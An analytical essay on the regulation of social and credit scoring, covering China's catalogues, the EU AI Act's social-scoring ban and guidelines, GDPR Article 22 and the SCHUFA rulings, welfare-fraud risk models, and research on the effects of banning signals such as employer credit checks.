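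The Chinese catalogues protect people less well than this suggests, because a city can punish something new by passing a local regulation, and cities continue to pass them. Chaoyang, in the north-east, adopted its own social credit regulation in June 2026 (Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee, *朝阳市社会信用条例*, 2026). As of January 2026, no national law limited such rules, more than three years after the government had published a draft (NPC Observer, *Social Credit System Development Law*, last updated January 2026).

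The remedies are also weak. Under the repair rules, the authority that recorded the offence also handles objections and decides whether to remove the record. If the restaurant company appeals against its penalty, the record normally stays public until the case is over, so the company could lose customers even if it eventually wins.

The catalogues also allow misconduct in one part of a person's life to bring penalties in others. Ni quoted approvingly an economist who described the core of the new financial blacklist as restricting people everywhere for being dishonest in one place. The limit on private schools even affects children who have no debts themselves. Listing such a penalty in a catalogue can make it lawful and predictable, but doesn't make it fair.

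The most serious objection is that the state both writes the catalogue and imposes the penalties. A list can stop junior officials from inventing offences, but the leadership can still add them. No study has compared the results of catalogues and bans, so the claim that catalogues work better rests on their clarity. Clarity helps where independent courts can enforce the list against the government, and such a country could use a catalogue to spell out what a ban covers, rather than to replace the ban.

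## What do bans on social scoring prohibit?

The EU's ban is general and doesn't list specific prohibited practices. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act forbids companies and public bodies from selling or using AI systems for social scoring, which it defines by a set of conditions. The ban applies only if a system meets all of them.

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it understands these conditions. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), states that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority.

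### The conditions

Article 5(1)(c) applies when:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time;
- it does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal traits that are known, inferred or predicted;
- the resulting score leads to worse treatment for some people; and
- this treatment either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to how the people behaved.

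Most of these terms are broad. Under the guidelines, sorting people by age or sex counts as classifying them even if nobody judges them. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal traits include income, address, health and type of car.

The reference to time excludes a one-off rating based on a single narrow setting. An employer that asks a language model to rate one interview is therefore probably outside the ban, but an employer that has it rate a year of an employee's messages may be covered. The Commission wants authorities to look at all the circumstances so that scorers can't use this condition to get around the law.

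Treatment can count as worse even if it causes no damage, as when a score singles people out for an extra inspection. The score need not be the only reason for the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important part. A ban can also apply when one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. Even a reward can count, because a housing office that moves high scorers up the waiting list moves everyone else down.

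Many ordinary scores meet all of these conditions except the last. A score's legality therefore usually depends on where the data came from and whether the treatment is justified.

### A welfare agency and a bank

One of the guidelines' examples is a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate which recipients of household allowances are committing fraud. Its data include the nationality of a recipient's spouse. The table compares this agency with a bank that uses repayment records to decide on loans, assuming that both use a learned model and several years of data.

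| Condition | Welfare agency | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation over time | Estimates the risk of fraud | Estimates the risk of default |
| Behaviour or traits | Spouse's nationality, among other facts | Whether the applicant paid on time |
| Worse treatment | Extra inspections | Refusal or higher interest |
| Unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Yes: nationality has no apparent connection with fraud | No: old loans are relevant to a new one |
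| Result | Prohibited | Allowed |

The bank could still break the law if it reacted too harshly. If it refused a customer every loan for ten years because one payment was three days late, the customer could argue that the treatment was disproportionate.

The welfare case becomes harder if the agency asked for the spouse's nationality on its own application form. Article 5(1)(c) refers to the context in which the data was originally collected, and here that context is the benefit itself. The guidelines also consider whether a fact has any apparent connection with the purpose of the score. That is a separate question, because a fact collected on the benefit's own form can still be irrelevant to that purpose.

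A court could then turn to the other alternative and find the inspections unjustified. But under that alternative, the court would compare the treatment with people's "social behaviour or its gravity", and marrying a foreigner isn't misbehaviour. The agency might argue that the comparison makes no sense for a trait. A recipient could reply that this is why the inspection has no justification. The recipient has the better argument, although the Article's wording doesn't settle the question.

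### Reactions are not part of the test

The test concerns how others treat a person after scoring them. Gaming and internalisation are not among its conditions.

If an employer gives its staff an app that scores their daily habits but never uses the scores, the ban doesn't apply, even if some employees internalise their scores, because nobody is treated worse as a result. But a town that cuts benefits over late library books can't defend its score by showing that residents now return their books on time.

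The Commission's guidelines accept that AI scoring can help to "steer good behaviour", and the Commission does not object to scoring merely because it changes behaviour. Gaming might still matter indirectly, because a bank would find it harder to justify refusing people over a fact that others can easily fake. But a court would have to interpret the word "unjustified" to include this consideration.

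### What the guidelines allow and forbid

The guidelines contain several pairs of cases in which similar organisations end up on opposite sides of the line.

| Purpose | Prohibited | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Setting life insurance premiums from unrelated spending data obtained from a bank | Raising a car premium in proportion to recorded speeding |
| Credit | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal traits | Using income, expenses and other financial circumstances |
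| Detecting fraud | Choosing tax returns to inspect by the taxpayer's social habits or internet connections | Checking customers' transactions within the service they use |
| Rewarding good conduct | Withdrawing residents' benefits for too little volunteering or late library books | Offering faster refunds to shoppers who return few goods |

In each allowed case, the organisation must also obey other laws and treat people proportionately. The shop may reward good customers because everyone else can still use the standard returns process.

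Some of the prohibited examples resemble systems that European governments have run. One is a labour agency that scores unemployed people on facts such as marital status and addiction. Poland profiled the unemployed similarly and dropped the system after it was found unconstitutional. Another is a tax authority that looks for childcare benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands money back. This example follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities drove many families into debt.

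The guidelines also describe an agency that scores families to find children at risk. It takes some children away after minor lapses by their parents, such as traffic fines or a few missed doctor's appointments. The aim is legitimate, but the treatment is grossly disproportionate to the parents' conduct.

Article 5(1)(c) protects only people, so it normally doesn't cover university rankings or companies' credit ratings. It may apply if an organisation's score combines the behaviour of its members and directly affects them, as when a school is rated on how its pupils behave. The ban also doesn't cover drivers' star ratings if the platform only averages the ratings passengers gave. If the platform feeds them into an AI system along with other information, the ban's usual test applies.

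### From "trustworthiness" to any social behaviour

The wording of the ban changed considerably while the EU negotiated the AI Act. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) traces the idea to a group of experts who advised the Commission in 2019. They worried about "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of a person's moral personality or integrity, on a large scale and in all areas of life. They distinguished it from scoring for one limited purpose, which they knew was already common.

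The Commission's 2021 draft followed this distinction fairly closely. Its ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and only scores of people's "trustworthiness". According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), social scoring was one of a few practices the Commission wanted to ban from the start, while the bans on emotion recognition and several other uses came later.

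In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the proposal but wanted it to cover private companies as well. The member states' governments and the European Parliament later agreed, so the ban now applies to a landlord's screening software as well as a ministry's. Lawmakers also dropped the word "trustworthiness", so the definition in the final text of 2024 covers evaluations of almost any kind and no longer singles out judgements of moral character.

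Fears about China influenced the ban, even though the Act never mentions the country. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, cited China's use of social scoring to control people as his example of what the EU would prohibit. The law firm Taylor Wessing had also linked the draft to China in *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act* (2021), which described a Chinese system that used AI to watch citizens in all areas of life and could lower a person's credit rating for crossing the road at a red light.

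China had no such national score. As early as 2022, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that some critics thought the ban might target something that did not exist, while others found it insufficient. Lawmakers may have dropped the references to public authorities and trustworthiness partly because they learned more about China. But the data protection authorities' request is a simpler explanation for dropping the reference to public authorities, and documents support it.

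### A flexible tool?

Genicot argues that the ban could do much more than keep a Chinese-style system out of Europe. He finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual whose design would not fit the definition, since any fact about someone can be a personal trait. Whether a score is legal must then depend on how it is used, so the same score can be lawful in one context and prohibited in another.

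Genicot's main example is the credit score, which a bank may use to decide on a loan. If an employer buys the same score to choose staff, the applicant suffers a disadvantage in a context other than lending, and Genicot thinks the ban could apply, whatever the credit agency intended. He compares this with a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice found that a SCHUFA score could itself be an automated decision because banks relied on it so heavily. He adds that a score with a single, specific purpose can break the law if the resulting treatment is disproportionate, and that the ban has no exceptions.

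This reading fits the text well. The guidelines also support much of it, but they don't confirm it independently, because Genicot sent a draft of his article to the Commission's team in August 2024. He notes that the guidelines reproduce some of its statements directly.

Courts are less certain to reach the results he hopes for. A landlord who checks a credit score could argue that paying rent and repaying a loan are closely related, since both mean paying a fixed sum every month. An employer who checks credit scores when hiring a gardener would find it harder to argue that repaying a loan is closely related to the job.

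Genicot also asks whether lenders may use the time of day at which someone applies online, or their activity on social networks. These differ under the wording of the ban because social network activity comes from outside the application, while the time is part of the application itself. A customer who objected to the use of the time would therefore probably have to show that the treatment was unjustified. Genicot expects the bank to reply that its model predicts defaults accurately, but doesn't say how a court should answer this defence.

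### Or too vague to draw a line?

The opposing view is that the ban's terms can't separate prohibited scoring from permitted scoring, so courts should interpret it narrowly. Almost all human behaviour is social, and any score used to distribute something scarce leaves somebody worse off. For example, if a ride-hailing platform gives its best-rated drivers the most lucrative trips, the others get what is left. The exemption for lawful evaluation is close to circular, because people consult the ban to find out whether an evaluation is lawful.

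The strongest objection from supporters of a narrow reading is that the term "unrelated context" doesn't specify which facts must be kept apart. Being related is a matter of degree, and learned models are good at finding links between distant parts of life. If a link in the data is enough to make two contexts related, the ban forbids very little. But someone's sexual orientation shouldn't affect their credit even if it predicted default, for reasons that have nothing to do with statistics. Society therefore has to decide which facts it wants to keep apart.

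They add that scoring is often the least bad way to allocate scarce resources. During the pandemic, hospitals used scores to decide which patients got a ventilator. Without AI, officials would still have to choose whom to inspect or help, perhaps more slowly and with more bias. On this view, courts should reserve the ban for extreme systems and leave the rest to audits, data protection law and rights of appeal. Courts could also exempt trial schemes that use scores only to give people feedback.

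The objection about related contexts is right, and it weakens Genicot's case too. But vagueness alone doesn't justify interpreting the ban narrowly. European courts regularly apply the principle of proportionality, and the welfare agency and the town with the library books are easy cases under any sensible interpretation. Limiting the ban to all-purpose government scores would also bring back a restriction that lawmakers deliberately removed.

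The narrow reading is more persuasive on fairness to scorers, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether it is breaking a law that carries very large fines. At present a lender with an unusual model can't be sure, and the guidelines often leave the answer to a "case-by-case assessment". A few court rulings on borderline cases would help both sides more than a general decision to interpret the ban broadly or narrowly.

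### Fines and inspections

Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the limit is 700 million euros. The lower limits of 15 million euros or 3% reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) apply to separate rules on AI models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

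National authorities enforce the ban on social scoring. Each country decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries an authority might be able to order a welfare agency to stop using a score but not to fine it. This gap is notable because many of the guidelines' examples concern the state. In an inspection, the supplier and the user of a system must each be able to show that they use only relevant data and that any worse treatment is justified. A person who suspects that a score has harmed them usually can't see that evidence.

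The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on enforcing it since 2 August 2025. In March 2026, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that no authority had yet announced any action over social scoring. In September, Denmark's digital agency reported that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In telemarketing, inspectors seem more likely to find manipulation than social scoring.

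The lack of cases by March 2026 doesn't show that scorers were obeying the law. The authorities had held their powers for only seven months, and people can't complain about a score they have never heard of.

### Bans outside the EU

In November 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The recommendation states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it isn't binding and doesn't define social scoring. Germany and Italy had proposed the wording with China in mind, but China accepted it without difficulty, presumably because it did not regard its own system as social scoring.

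A binding Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, borrows much of the EU's language. Like the EU ban, it refers to social behaviour, to known, inferred or predicted traits, and to treatment that is disproportionate or happens in an unrelated context. It also covers treatment that infringes a right under the constitution or other law. But it applies only to government bodies that use a system with the intent to assign a social score or a similar rating.

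These differences would change the results in the earlier cases. A Texas welfare agency could argue that it meant to estimate fraud, not to give anyone a social score, although the words "similar rating" might defeat that argument. In the EU, an agency's intention would matter much less. The Texas ban doesn't apply to an employer that buys credit scores to choose staff, because the employer is a private company.

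Other countries have followed different versions of the EU text. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 restricts systems that classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, in wording close to the final Article. A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 is nearer to the Commission's first draft. It would forbid public authorities to use a universal score to control access to goods, services and public programmes illegitimately or disproportionately. Because that ban covers only public authorities, it would not apply to a Brazilian bank that scored its customers on their friends. A European bank that did this would have to explain what a customer's friends have to do with the loan.

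## Which scoring do the bans leave in place?

The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies only to AI systems, so a European bank could score its customers on their friends without breaking the ban if its scorecard did not count as AI. The ban also does not cover AI scoring that uses relevant data and treats people proportionately. Most scoring therefore remains legal under the Act, though other laws restrict much of it.

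### When does a scorecard count as AI?

The AI Act defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but lawmakers did not settle how much of a system the data must shape. Poretschkin's proposed levels of inference show which systems are in doubt.

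| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Points table written by hand | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed equation | Plain logistic regression | Disputed |
| 2 | Which facts from a given list enter the equation | Logistic regression with automatic selection of facts | Disputed |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree | Yes |
| 4 | The features as well | Neural network | Yes |

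The two disputed levels matter because lenders often use logistic regression. Blasek (2025) gives it as an example of the methods SCHUFA used under Germany's previous scoring law.

In 2025 the Commission published guidelines that seem to place logistic regression outside the definition of AI. It reasoned that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with the Act's preamble, which describes the ability to infer as going beyond basic data processing. During the negotiations, the member states' governments had listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique, but the final definition names no techniques.

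Industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI. The Commission's guidelines support their doubts but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The better argument is that logistic regression does count, because lawmakers put credit scoring on the Act's list of high-risk uses and would hardly have done so if they had meant to exempt one of the most common ways to score credit.

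The way people build a scorecard can also change its legal status. Both of Poretschkin's scorecards end in a logistic regression, but the one with bands set by an algorithm is at level 3, while the one the researchers built by hand is at level 1. Because a regulator who examined only the final equation would miss this difference, Poretschkin classifies the whole process by its most data-driven step.

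If an analyst merges two of the algorithm's income bands because they carry the same points, the scorecard stays at level 3, because the algorithm still drew the rest of the structure. If she discards all the algorithm's bands and draws her own, the scorecard falls only to level 2, because an algorithm still selected the facts. It reaches level 1 only if she also selects the facts herself.

The two scorecards ranked borrowers almost equally well, so a lender could probably leave level 3 without losing much accuracy. This way around the Act is possible but undocumented. Boris, who had paid late once, would lose about the same number of points under either scorecard, but his protection under the Act could depend on who set the bands.

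### Scoring that the Act allows as high-risk

The Act classes many AI systems that score people for important decisions as high-risk, so organisations may use them if they meet certain duties. These systems include AI for credit scoring, recruitment, the assessment of employees, life and health insurance, public benefits and predictions of reoffending. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so these duties do not apply to an insurer that scores customers' driving.

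Suppliers can avoid the high-risk label if their AI performs only a narrow task. But Genicot points out that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring a person is a form of profiling.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for credit, insurance, hiring and the other listed uses (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which gives a lender a reason to launch a new model before the duties start.

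In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk under this draft, whatever else it does. This should make it harder to present a credit score as part of a fraud check, since the Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the high-risk rules on credit.

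Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that financial regulation already sets strict rules for banks' models, so the delay does not leave banks unregulated. But much of that regulation protects the bank against losses rather than the applicant against an unfair refusal. A bank could also meet all the high-risk duties and still refuse Boris because of one late payment.

### Adverts and companies

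Companies also score people to decide who sees an advert. Genicot notes that marketing is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban allow targeted advertising based on people's preferences if it complies with other laws. Those laws include data protection, rules against misleading consumers, and the Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target adverts.

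A score used for advertising can still affect who gets a loan. If a bank shows its cheapest offer only to people with high scores, others may never learn of it and so have no decision to appeal. American banks have long used credit scores to decide who receives credit card offers. A European lender could likewise shift some of its selection of borrowers from loan decisions to advertising, but this too is only a possibility.

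Companies have even less protection, because both the ban and EU data protection law cover only people. These laws cover a plumber who trades under her own name, but if she founds a limited company, a credit agency can score the company without the same restrictions. If a bank also checks her own payment history before lending to the company, the laws cover that check.

### From a child-risk score to Article 22

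In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that scored children to prevent disabilities. It used doctors' check-up certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation. Children it identified as at risk could face compulsory referral to special education. Children from the poorest and most insecure families were more likely to be labelled at risk. Criticism of GAMIN played a decisive role in France's 1978 ban on decisions that judged people's behaviour solely from an automated profile.

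The French rule inspired a 1995 EU directive and then Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. GAMIN used traditional statistics, and Article 22 also applies whether or not a score counts as AI, so a lender could not avoid it by drawing its bands by hand.

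An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, such as letting the person ask for a human review and contest the result.

For years, credit agencies seemed to fall outside Article 22 because they did not grant or refuse loans. That changed after a bank refused a woman a loan and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score of 85.96%. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the rest as a business secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

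In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called the ruling groundbreaking for AI-based decisions in general, not just those about lending. An employer that rejects nearly every applicant with a low AI score can hardly avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person send the rejection letter.

But the Court did not draw a precise line. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants who fall below its cut-off, they are plainly following the score, but if they approve 40 after reading payslips, the score is probably not decisive. Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it remained unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains that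 national courts must decide this case by case.

### How SCHUFA and the courts responded

After the ruling, SCHUFA announced that its customers considered the score important but "generally not the only decisive factor" (Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be the sole determinant of creditworthiness*). This described what lenders said they already did. It also didn't settle whether lenders drew strongly on the score, which was the Court's test, because a lender can do that while also considering other factors.

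SCHUFA had made a more concrete change before the ruling. In March 2023 an adviser to the Court criticised how long credit agencies kept records of people released from their remaining debts after insolvency. SCHUFA and its rival Creditreform then cut that period from three years to six months, according to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers*.

There is little public evidence of how lenders changed their contracts or approval procedures. A bank could have an employee confirm almost every score and call the result a human decision, but it is unclear whether any lender has done this because of the ruling. European data protection authorities had already rejected this approach in their guidance on Article 22, which requires human oversight to be meaningful.

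Applicants also struggled to prove how a bank had used their score. In July 2025 Munich's higher regional court wrote that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere calculation of a score (OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025*, 2025). Claimants had to explain specifically how a decision about them had depended solely, or at least largely, on the score.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for applicants to show that a score led to a refusal. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract soon afterwards, courts now presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the score to lightning and the refusal to thunder. The applicant no longer needs the company's internal files to make a case.

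The same rulings limited what people can find out in advance. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, including the procedures and principles behind a score. A court in Dresden went further and required SCHUFA, more or less routinely, to disclose how it weighted its criteria. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the Federal Court sent four such cases back to Dresden. The Federal Court held that people can demand the detailed calculation only after a score has caused them a real disadvantage.

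Hubrig objects that this turns a right to information into a mere tool for limiting damage. The objection is strongest for scores with undisclosed formulas, such as SCHUFA's separate mortgage score, because an applicant may lose a house before she can learn how the score works. It is weaker for SCHUFA's new general score, since anyone can check its points table before applying.

### The credit rules of November 2026

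The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 2026, restricts the data lenders may use. They must assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not obtain data from social networks or use sensitive data, such as data about health. A bank that took lists of its customers' friends from a social network would break this rule even if its scorecard did not use AI.

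Borrowers also have a right to a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. The AI Act contains a similar right, but it applies only where other EU laws do not provide one. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that credit applicants must rely on the directive instead.

Górski doubts that technical explanations will help people much. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to the refusal, or that it would have approved someone aged 50. The applicant cannot become younger and still does not know whether the lender was entitled to use age. Górski therefore wants lenders to give a legal justification as well as an account of the calculation. The justification would be more useful in a dispute, because the applicant could challenge it without understanding the model.

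Germany added its own rule, section 37a of its data protection act, on 20 November 2026. It bars credit scores from using age, sex, names, account movements and address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). People may argue over whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived in a flat, which counts towards SCHUFA's new score.

The list binds fewer scorers than it appears to. On 26 November the German data protection authorities decided that section 37a applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026). They reasoned that EU law lets a country make exceptions to Article 22 but not set its own rules on when companies may process particular data. Other scores still need a legal basis under the GDPR. A company that relies on its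 legitimate interests should consider the lawmakers' reasons for the list when it weighs those interests against the customer's.

The ban on using the forbidden facts is therefore binding when a score decides the outcome, but only a consideration when the score informs an employee's decision. This gives lenders another reason to claim that their staff decide. The consumer federation vzbv asked in June whether the new rules would reliably cover all external credit scores, and the authorities' answer suggests that they do not.

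The authorities also objected to credit checks that some online shops run before a customer has chosen how to pay. Customers rarely notice these checks, and the shops offer payment by invoice only if the result is good. The authorities consider this unlawful in principle, according to *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026). A shop should wait until the customer picks a payment method that puts the shop at risk of not being paid. Otherwise, someone who intended to pay immediately might accumulate checks for credit she never wanted, and those checks can lower her SCHUFA score.

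### What happened to welfare-fraud scores

Courts and regulators had stopped some welfare-fraud scores before the AI Act's ban applied, so these cases can show how officials respond. The Dutch system SyRI combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government abandoned SyRI, but the court had objected to the lack of safeguards rather than to fraud scoring itself.

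In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had continued to use an adapted version of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods. The Dutch parliament later passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that allows certain partnerships of public bodies to pool data against fraud and serious crime. The adapted version of SyRI is a documented case of scoring that continued in a less visible form, but there is no comparable evidence that lenders have redrawn their bands by hand or added token reviews to avoid legal limits on scoring.

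As the Dutch childcare benefits scandal unfolded, by contrast, the tax authority stopped using a risk model that took nationality into account. It had also kept a register of fraud signals, the FSV, with data from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. FPF reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose.

Much of the later dispute has been about compensation. In one case the finance ministry wrote to a person on the register that they were not eligible for compensation, and the Council of State held that people can challenge such a letter in court. Dutch governments have also planned to pay childcare providers directly rather than parents, which would remove much of the reason to score parents.

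France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a risk score for more than a decade to choose which households to inspect. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published code from older versions, in which low income and unemployment raised a household's score. In October 2024 a group of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. Officials carry out the inspections, which makes it harder to challenge the scoring under Article 22 of the GDPR. Genicot asks whether a decision is still automated when an algorithm selects the suspect and a human then investigates.

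The French code also used logistic regression, so the agency could argue that its score is not AI and that the ban does not apply. Sweden's social insurance agency could not easily argue this about the machine-learning system it used to select parents for checks on benefits for the care of sick children. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that this system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. A French family and a Swedish family could therefore be inspected in similar ways and for similar reasons, but only the Swedish family could be confident that the AI Act covered the score.

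## When one signal is banned, what do deciders use instead?

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants. Twenty have a bad credit record, and 30% of them will default. The other 80 have a clean record, and 5% of them will default. That makes six defaults in the first group and four in the second, or ten in all. If a law deletes the records, the lender can't tell the groups apart, and everyone looks like a 10% risk. People with a bad record now look a third as risky as before and people with a clean one look twice as risky, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

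Who gains depends on the lender's cut-off. A lender that accepts risks of up to 12% now lends to the 20 people with bad records as well as the other 80. One that accepts risks of up to 8% now refuses everybody, including the 80 people it would have lent to before the deletion. Many lenders would raise their interest rates instead. To break even on a one-year loan, with no other costs and nothing recovered from defaulters, a lender must charge about 5.3% interest at a 5% risk and 11.1% at a 10% risk.

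Borrowers with clean records lose more where bad records are common. If 50 of the 100 applicants had bad records, everyone would look like a 17.5% risk, three and a half times the true risk for those with clean records.

### Finding a replacement

A lender that has lost the records will look for other signals, meaning facts that help it estimate what it can't see directly. Signal substitution means switching to other information when a law forbids or removes one kind. Suppose the lender knows who rents, and renting itself has no effect on default. Fifteen of the 20 people with bad records rent, compared with 25 of the 80 with clean ones.

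| Applicants | Number | Estimated risk with records | With no information | With housing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, owns home | 55 | 5% | 10% | 7.1% |
| Clean record, rents | 25 | 5% | 10% | 14.4% |
| Bad record, owns home | 5 | 30% | 10% | 7.1% |
| Bad record, rents | 15 | 30% | 10% | 14.4% |

Renters with a clean record do worst. They look almost three times as risky as they are, and would have been better off if the lender had known nothing at all. Homeowners with a bad record gain the most.

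Banning a signal can hurt a group that scores badly on it, as Bartik and Nelson (2025) show in *Deleting a Signal*. The losers are typically the people for whom the banned information was most precise relative to the other signals available.

An employer might judge applicants by an interview and a credit report, both of which are noisy measures of how well someone will work. Let true quality have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the noise in each signal have a standard deviation s. The employer's best estimate is then:

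estimate = (sum of each signal ÷ s²) / (1 + sum of each 1 ÷ s²)

The credit report has s = 1 for everyone. The interview has s = 1 for group A but 1.6 for group B. An applicant who scores 2 on both signals gets an estimate of 1.33 in group A and 1.16 in group B. Without the credit report, the estimates fall to 1.00 and 0.56. An employer that hires anyone above 0.8 would have hired both applicants before the ban and now hires only the one from group A. When the interview is unreliable, the employer stays close to the average, and a good applicant has no other way to stand out. (In a job where the employer rejects only the weakest, group B would benefit, because poor information hides weak applicants too.)

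The gap between 1 and 1.6 is realistic, because Bartik and Nelson estimated that the noise in screening tools such as interviews has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones.

### Employers without credit reports

In 2007 Washington became the first American state to restrict employers' use of credit reports, and by late 2018 eleven states had done so. Supporters argued that bad credit kept people from getting the jobs they needed to repair it. Most of the laws exempt jobs in finance, and many exempt managers or people who handle sensitive information. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare changes in states with a ban to changes elsewhere.

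Bartik and Nelson found that bans on employer credit checks lowered job-finding rates for Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Involuntary separations among Black new hires rose by 4 percentage points, which suggests that employers were making worse matches.

Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, looked for substitute signals in 74 million online job advertisements. They found that, after a ban, more jobs in areas with low credit scores required a degree and previous experience. Employment rose by 1.9% to 3.3% in small neighbourhoods where the average credit score was below 620, but fell in relative terms where it was between 630 and 650. A later version of the paper, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, puts the gain in the lowest-scoring neighbourhoods at 3.7% to 7.5%, so it is clearer that employment rose there than by how much.

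The losses fit the deletion example, since people in the slightly better neighbourhoods could no longer show that their credit was passable. Both versions also found that the bans raised unemployment among Black adults of prime working age by one percentage point relative to white adults.

Some employers may have advertised fewer jobs. Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, compared occupations covered by a ban with exempt ones in the same county, and with the same occupations in other states. Vacancies fell by 5.5% in the covered occupations. They fell more in counties where many people had poor credit, and less in occupations where employers had other common signals, such as a college degree. Moves straight from one job to another also rose in the affected industries. Employers may have used current employment as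 another substitute for credit checks, since it shows that someone can do a job.

### People in financial trouble did gain

The laws seem to have helped the people they were meant for. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) used a survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Among unemployed people who had failed to meet them, the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28%. On average, these people found work roughly seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. The gain appeared only among those whose last job was of a kind the ban covered, so a general improvement in the local economy is unlikely to explain it. The people who benefited also stayed longer in their new jobs.

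Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change for unemployed people who weren't in financial distress. But this group is large, so a small loss spread across it would be hard to detect. In the states that passed bans, people in financial distress accounted for about 26% of unemployment spells. Before the bans, 21.5% of them found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of the others. A 28% higher rate would raise the 21.5% to about 27%. A drop of just under two percentage points among the others would offset that gain and leave total employment unchanged, and the estimates can't rule out such a drop.

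The findings are therefore compatible. A ban can help people with bad credit and still harm Black job-seekers as a group, because many of them have decent credit and lose the chance to prove it. Ballance and colleagues found both gains and losses in neighbouring bands of the credit distribution. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the surveys. Friedberg and colleagues used a survey that covers few Black job-seekers in the states with bans. When they applied the sample rules of the survey behind Bartik and Nelson's result, their estimate moved towards that result.

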